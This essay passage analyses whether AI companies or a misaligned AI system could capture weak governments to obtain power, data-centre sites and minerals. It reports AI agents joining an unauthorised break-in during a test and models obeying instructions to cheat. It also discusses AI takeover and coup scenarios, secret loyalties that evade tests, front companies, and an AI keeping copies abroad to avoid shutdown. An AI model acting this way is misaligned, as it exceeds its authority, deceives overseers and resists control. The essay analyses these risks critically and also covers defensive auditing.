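The sites chosen so far fit this objection. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) estimates that SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts of data centres under construction in November 2026. It reports that SpaceX aims for about 13 gigawatts in 2027, roughly as much as Google has built since 1999. SpaceX plans to put some of this on its rocket campuses, and it has announced two more data centres at Southaven. None of the host countries that Yew and colleagues name resembles Guinea or Congo.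 However, these are the projects that companies choose to publicise, not a full count of the world's data centres.

The costs point the same way. Knuhtsen and colleagues think that 10 gigawatts could bring in more than $300 billion a year, which is about $30 billion per gigawatt, or $82 million a day. Suppose electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would then spend

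1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $526 million

A year's electricity for the data centre costs less than a week of its revenue. If a weak state offered the same electricity for free, the operator would lose money by accepting if power cuts or political trouble stopped the data centre for more than about six days a year. The revenue figure is a forecast by analysts who are enthusiastic about SpaceX's plans, but even if it is four times too high, the operator would lose money after 26 days of stoppages a year. Cheap land is an even weaker incentive than free electricity.

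The same forecast suggests why a company might not wait for a permit. The 27 turbines in the NAACP's original complaint could power data centres earning about $41 million a day. If a court counted one violation per turbine, the maximum penalty would be

27 × $124,426 ≈ $3.4 million a day

or about 8 per cent of that revenue. A court could count more violations, and revenue is not profit. xAI also argues that it relied on the regulator's exemption, so it may not have expected any penalty. But for an operator in this position, an order to switch off would be a much more serious threat than a fine.

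AI companies may find it harder to buy land and power openly. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that American voters overwhelmingly rejected data-centre projects and initiatives in the elections of 3 November 2026. The power company Entergy backed away from its promise that customers would not have to pay for the infrastructure needed by a huge data centre in Louisiana. If enough communities refuse data centres, operators will have to look for sites elsewhere.

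AI companies would still have better options than a weak state. Some American towns and states want the tax revenue, and a rich autocracy like the United Arab Emirates can offer land and reliable power after negotiations with very few people. A government without enough electricity for its own citizens would be much less attractive.

### What an operator can't buy elsewhere

The objection is weaker for minerals, because an operator can't choose where they are. An operator that disliked Congo's politics could get copper elsewhere, since Chile, Peru, Australia and the United States all mine a lot of it. Cobalt would be harder to get elsewhere, because Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's supply and no other country could replace it quickly.

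Even so, an operator that needs cobalt doesn't need a cobalt mine. Congo's mines sell to foreign buyers, so an operator can buy cobalt at the market price without dealing with the Congolese government. It can also use less, since many batteries now contain no cobalt.

Companies can buy a metal on the market only while the producing country's government allows exports. In February 2025 Congo suspended cobalt exports because the price had fallen too low, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. During those months, even a buyer with unlimited money could not have shipped new supplies from Congo without the government's permission. If automated factories ever doubled their output every year or so, their owners would need many new mines, and existing producers would have little to sell them. The owners would then have to ask for permits in whichever countries had the ore.

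Those owners could still bargain openly, as KoBold has. Capturing the government becomes more tempting when it refuses to sell, when a rival already holds the deposit, or when the operator wants to keep competitors away from the deposit.

The objection also assumes that the operator can apply under its own name. A company whose home government had banned its project could not openly apply for a gigawatt of power in Norway or Texas, and neither could an AI system hiding behind a front company. Either might accept power cuts in a country whose government asks applicants few questions.

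## Which parts of political capture an AI system could carry out

Anyone capturing a government to acquire an asset needs information, money, access to the people who decide, their trust, a legal owner for the asset, and a way to enforce the right to it afterwards. AI can already do much of the reading, writing and calculating involved. It helps much less where one person has to trust another, or where a court has to recognise an owner. The table's entries for each need are judgements, not measurements.

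| What a captor needs | A person or company using AI | An AI system acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information | AI could do most of the research | The same, except for what people never write down |
| Money | Firms that can afford advanced AI already have enough | It could hold some, but banks and ministries want a named payer |
| Access | AI helps a little, but a well-connected person still helps more | It would have to hire or deceive somebody |
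| Trust | AI helps very little | Probably the hardest part |
| A legal owner | An ordinary company | A front, who could keep the asset |
| Enforcement | Courts, police and treaties, if the deal was honest | Only through the front |

### Information and money

An AI system can read a country's mining law, company filings and court judgments in an afternoon, and software like KoBold's helps judge what lies underground. But much of what a captor needs to know is not on paper. In Guinea the most valuable fact was that one of President Conté's wives could get him to pressure a mines minister. Written records are also likely to be scarcest where institutions are weakest, because elites there settle things in private. Research by an AI system would therefore reveal more about a state like South Africa, where Eskom's board kept minutes and its managers sent emails, than about Conté's Guinea.

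Lack of money rarely held captors back. BSGR's side paid Touré less than 1 per cent of the price Vale agreed to pay. An AI system acting alone could control cryptocurrency, since using a wallet requires a secret key but no name. But it would usually need a bank account to pay a licence fee or buy a mine, and banks have to ask who their customers are.

### Persuading voters and persuading ministers

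The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments on the public. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

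The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. Conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that using ten times more computing power in training made a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Persuasion increased more when they used a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change the person's mind most. This raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Neither an operator nor its opponents would therefore need the most advanced system to persuade people.

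Models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to moral values. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Personal information, such as age, party and the reasons for an opinion, added a surprisingly small 0.43 points on average. This counts against the idea that an AI system could study a minister and find exactly the right words, but it isn't evidence about whether the system could find out that the minister was in debt.

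Experiments during real elections found smaller effects. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, and about a third of that, a little over one point, lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

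None of these experiments involved officials deciding on a real permit, and ministers differ from survey respondents. A respondent loses nothing by changing an answer, but a minister who signs away a deposit can lose a career or go to prison. Ministers also hear from advisers, rivals and other companies, and they know that whoever is talking to them wants something. Ahmed Kanté resisted pressure from his own president for about a year, so a clever argument from a stranger probably would not have moved him.

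Persuasion might help a captor more by changing who holds office. In 2017, for example, a small number of delegates decided the ANC's leadership contest. But party delegates know the candidates and have jobs at stake, so they too differ from survey respondents. AI would probably also struggle to persuade herders in Madagascar that they had not lost their pasture.

### Staff who do what they are told

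Capturing a government takes a lot of office work, and every employee who does it is a possible witness. Replacing some of them with software would leave fewer possible witnesses, provided the software followed instructions.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and language models would follow instructions to cheat. Participants earned more money when they reported higher rolls of a die. Some delegated the reporting by sending written instructions to another person or to a language model. People and models both followed honest instructions almost every time. When the instructions called for complete cheating, about 42 per cent of the people obeyed, compared with about 93 per cent for GPT-4.

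Delegation also changed what participants were willing to ask for. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they just had to set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Bosses have long kept themselves similarly ignorant by demanding results without asking how their staff got them.

Lying about a die roll is very different from bribing a minister, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Explicit bans on cheating made the models less likely to obey instructions to cheat, but usually did not stop them completely. Newer models may refuse more often, especially if someone asks for help with a bribe, but a captor rarely needs to ask so plainly. For example, a request to draft the press statement announcing the removal of Eskom's chairman would have looked like ordinary office work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled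 Coups* (2025) makes a similar point about misuse that resembles lawful lobbying, and warns that the pattern may become visible only over many sessions.

An AI system may not obey its instructions either. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking part in a security test joined an unauthorised break-in at another company, according to the evaluator METR.

### Access and trust

AI can get a message in front of powerful people. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, *The Washington Post* reported. An American official said the attempts had failed. Even if such a trick worked, it would get a captor only one conversation, and the minister would feel cheated on learning the truth. By contrast, Gertler's friendship with Joseph Kabila gave him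 access for many years.

A company that uses AI can build trust with officials much as those who capture governments always have, because it can still send a director to dinner with a minister.

An AI system acting alone could try to build a reputation by paying promptly and keeping small promises for years. It could also pay in advance, but then it would have to trust the official. Touré accepted a promise of later instalments from BSGR's side, but few people would rely on such a promise from a system whose developer might shut it down before the payments were due. A system that hid behind a human front would avoid this problem, because the official would be trusting that person, but the system would then have to trust them too.

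### Who would own the mine?

No major legal system treats an AI system as a person, so it cannot own land, hold a concession or sue. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but this was mostly publicity. The European Parliament suggested in the same year that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed such a law. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

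The law generally treats an AI system's actions as those of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer for wrong advice from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An operator could not easily escape blame for a bribe by saying that its AI system made the offer, though a prosecutor might still have to prove that the operator knew about it.

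An AI system might be able to use a company as its legal entity. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some US states' rules for limited liability companies are flexible enough to let software control a company that has no human members. Critics reply that these states normally dissolve a company left without members, and that judges would be unlikely to accept such a structure. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed an algorithm to manage one kind of company. Delaware requires all of a corporation's directors to be human, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director.

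A ministry that grants mining rights also usually wants to know who will run the mine, pay the tax and be responsible for accidents. In practice an AI system would need a person to hold the rights, and the law would treat that person as the real owner. If that person sold the mine and kept the money, the system could not sue. It could threaten to reveal the arrangement, but doing so would also put the mine at risk.

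Enforcement against everyone else has the same weakness. A company can call the police when villagers block the road, or start investor–state arbitration when a government cancels its licence. An AI system's front company could do both until someone asked who controlled it. Since 2022 ICSID has required parties to disclose who is funding their case and, if the funder is a company, who owns and controls that company. If the front company had paid bribes, it would probably lose the arbitration, as BSGR did.

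### Albania's AI minister

A captor might not need to befriend officials if the government had already handed their decisions to software. Albania has gone furthest towards this, at least in its announcements. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website. A decree made Rama himself responsible for the virtual ministry (Kayser-Bril, *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*). Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), which quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. The actor whose face and voice Diella uses has sued the government, saying she agreed only to the chatbot. The government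 rejects her claim.

AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, also manages the state's computer systems and procurement processes. In December 2025 a court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest in a corruption case. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

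Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors call a central figure in the group, on 26 August 2026. By mid-August, the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash, and prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director and deputy director but had not indicted them. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

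Diella was not choosing the winners, so the case does not show that AI failed to stop corruption. It does show a weak point, which is that whoever controls the agency running the software can influence every decision the software makes. Kayser-Bril argues that this could make corruption safer for the people who commit it. Officials who rig a tender today need accomplices, whereas someone who altered the code or the training data could favour a bidder without leaving a trace. An AI company that supplied such a system to a mining ministry would be in a similar position. So would a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, if the ministry installed it unknowingly.

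Albania has continued with its plans. In October 2026 Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the country would start using AI in public procurement that autumn. In November Diella presented a reform of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026).

### Conquistadors and their allies

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that an AI system would not need overwhelming power to take over a country. He points to three European commanders of the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire, each starting with a few hundred men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about six years.

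All three had better weapons than their enemies, but not unbeatable ones. Their guns took minutes to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. In Kokotajlo's account, conquest is largely diplomacy. A small force wins a battle, gains allies and grows by using them in the next battle. An AI system might likewise begin by helping one faction against another, and so never face the whole state at once.

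Critics object that smallpox and other diseases from Europe were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that it helped the Spaniards mainly by weakening and dividing their enemies. That reply is fair, but it supports a narrower claim, that a small force may be able to win when a state is already in chaos. This is less surprising, and we can infer little from it about a weak government in an ordinary year.

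Local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's own figure, 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native. These peoples had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so it is misleading to say that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. The Spaniards also left many local rulers and tax systems in place and took much longer to gain direct control. This makes the precedent more relevant to state capture, however, because Gertler did not govern Congo either and did not need to.

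The examples also make success look more likely than it was. Kokotajlo estimates that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and Cortés and Pizarro nearly failed too.

A closer precedent is the East India Company, a private firm. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal after making a secret deal with his commander, Mir Jafar, whom it then put on the throne. Eight years later it won the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company had its own soldiers, ships and forts, and had traded in Bengal for more than a century, so it could offer far more than advice. Britain's parliament later brought the company under government control.

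### Coups with fewer people

A coup normally needs soldiers who agree to take part, as some did in Madagascar. Forethought argues that AI much more capable than today's could remove this need in three ways:

- A ruler could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the ruler.
- The head of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, which would pass the army's tests and later take the company's side.
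- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

Unlike the first two, the third does not depend on governments and armies already using AI widely, so it is more relevant to a poor country with an old-fashioned army. An operator could give one faction there far better advice than its opponents had. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions, so the faction might not need many troops, but it would still need some.

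Forethought thinks the greatest danger comes from leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and says AI-enabled coups could happen even in established democracies. Another argument, made in 2026, is that these coups would happen first in developing countries, which use AI models from the United States or China that they cannot inspect or change. The developers' rules mostly protect people in the developers' own countries, so a model that would refuse to help with a coup in Washington might help with one elsewhere. A foreign company or government that wants minerals could offer its AI to a small local group in exchange for a mining concession.

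The precedents for this argument are mixed. The conflict that led to Guatemala's 1954 coup centred on the United Fruit Company's land, but the CIA organised the coup. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that technicians from China's Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents, which Huawei denied. These cases suggest that foreign technology would more often help a ruler stay in power than help an outsider take it.

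Poor countries are also likely to automate their armies later than rich ones, which leaves more soldiers who can refuse an order. However, a small government may buy all its AI from one supplier. Forethought recommends that armies use several suppliers so that no single company can build a secret loyalty into all their AI systems, but a country with a small budget might not be able to afford that.

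### What would get in the way

Small groups have won before, but the ones in the history books had partners who trusted them or needed them. Trust takes time, and AI may not shorten it much. A system could write to a thousand officials at once, which would be a great advantage in open lobbying. For a secret deal it would be dangerous. Suppose each person who learns of the plan has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is then

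0.95ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people. With five people it is 77 per cent. With 23, the number of people the South African inquiry implicated or blamed over Optimum, it is 31 per cent, and with 100 it is less than 1 per cent. The 5 per cent is made up, and a captor with good information would choose people who were less likely to talk. But an AI system gains most from doing things on a large scale, and a conspiracy has to stay small.

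Officials can also turn on their partner, as Touré turned on BSGR. An AI system with no legal standing would be even easier to extort, because it could not complain to anyone and exposure might lead to its shutdown. It might also have evidence against the official, which could keep both of them quiet for a while. That arrangement breaks down when a prosecutor offers a lighter sentence for cooperating, which only the official can accept.

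Other people will have AI too. A rival company could use it to work out who was paying whom, or to make a better bid. Officials could use it to find out what their approval is worth. Touré could have learned from a chatbot that she was asking too little. If AI is widely available, more of the captor's profit would go to the officials, though the public might be no better off. This argument fails if one operator has far more capable AI than everyone else for a long time.

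Foreign powers would probably notice a large deal over a strategic mineral or a power plant for a new data centre, but they might not stop it. American sanctions came too late to prevent Gertler's purchases in Congo. A foreign power might also want to take the captor's place. Foreign intervention would be a much more serious threat to a misaligned AI system than to a mining company, because governments that are rivals in most things might agree that they wanted the system shut down.

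### A state that hosts a misaligned AI

A government might knowingly take in a misaligned AI system, even if the system didn't hide what it was, much as some countries take in fugitives and their money. No government is known to have taken in such a system.

The nearest model is offshore finance. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI companies to avoid regulation as the rich avoid tax, by spreading their business across countries. In his example, a firm that wants to interfere in a neighbouring country's election uses a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm from Ireland and a data centre in Brazil. He compares this to shipowners registering their vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. Small countries earn good money from such arrangements, so some might do the same for AI. The comparison with ships is limited, though, because a data centre can't move away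 from trouble. Nussbaum was also writing about companies, so his analogy doesn't show that states would shelter a system that nobody controls.

The host government would gain rent and a very capable adviser that might help with anything from tax collection to cyberattacks. A ruler who expected to lose power soon might find this arrangement especially attractive. The AI system would gain electricity, officials willing to sign permits, and protection from foreign police. It might not need a front if the government held the land and the power station for it.

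Each side would also have good reason to fear the other. The host could cut off the power, copy the system or sell it to a great power, which might pay more for it than the system could pay the host. The system could protect itself by keeping copies abroad, but the host would then have less control over it. The ruler would risk becoming unnecessary, as the nawabs of Bengal did after the East India Company took over tax collection. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect, and a ruler with a few technicians would have little chance of discovering the system's real goals.

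Foreign governments might act before the AI and its host government come into conflict. Nussbaum recalls the scathing reaction to a 2023 article in *Time* that suggested destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. The idea might seem less outrageous if a government were openly hosting a dangerous system. A less drastic option would be for other countries to refuse to sell the host new chips.

The governments most willing to host an AI system would therefore tend to be the least useful to it. A country already under heavy sanctions has little to lose, but it probably has an unreliable grid and trouble buying chips. A rich state with plenty of electricity could be an excellent host, but it has a great deal to lose and can earn money from ordinary AI companies instead. The arrangement looks most plausible if the system needs only a small site or if the ruler underestimates the risk.

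### What AI could do for the defenders

Investigators spend much of their time reading and comparing documents, which AI does well. In minutes, software could check every auction for hidden links between bidders, like those auditors and journalists found in India's coal sales. It could also compare the price of a mining stake with recent valuations, which would have flagged the Mutanda sale before Gécamines signed.

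The best evidence comes from Brazil, where a lottery chose which towns to audit. The economists Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a program on the towns' budgets and the auditors' findings, then tested it on other towns. In their simulations, auditing the towns where the program predicted corruption would have caught almost twice as many corrupt towns as the same number of audits assigned by lottery.

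The simulation used past audits, so mayors could not adapt to the software. Mayors who learned which budget items looked suspicious could move the theft elsewhere in the accounts. The lottery also frightened mayors who looked honest, because they could still be audited. An audit agency would probably do best to choose some towns with software and keep choosing others at random.

Even if an auditor's AI were as good as a captor's, the captor might still win, because the auditor needs someone to act on the result. A president who controlled the auditors could ignore the AI's warnings about friends and send the auditors to towns run by the opposition.
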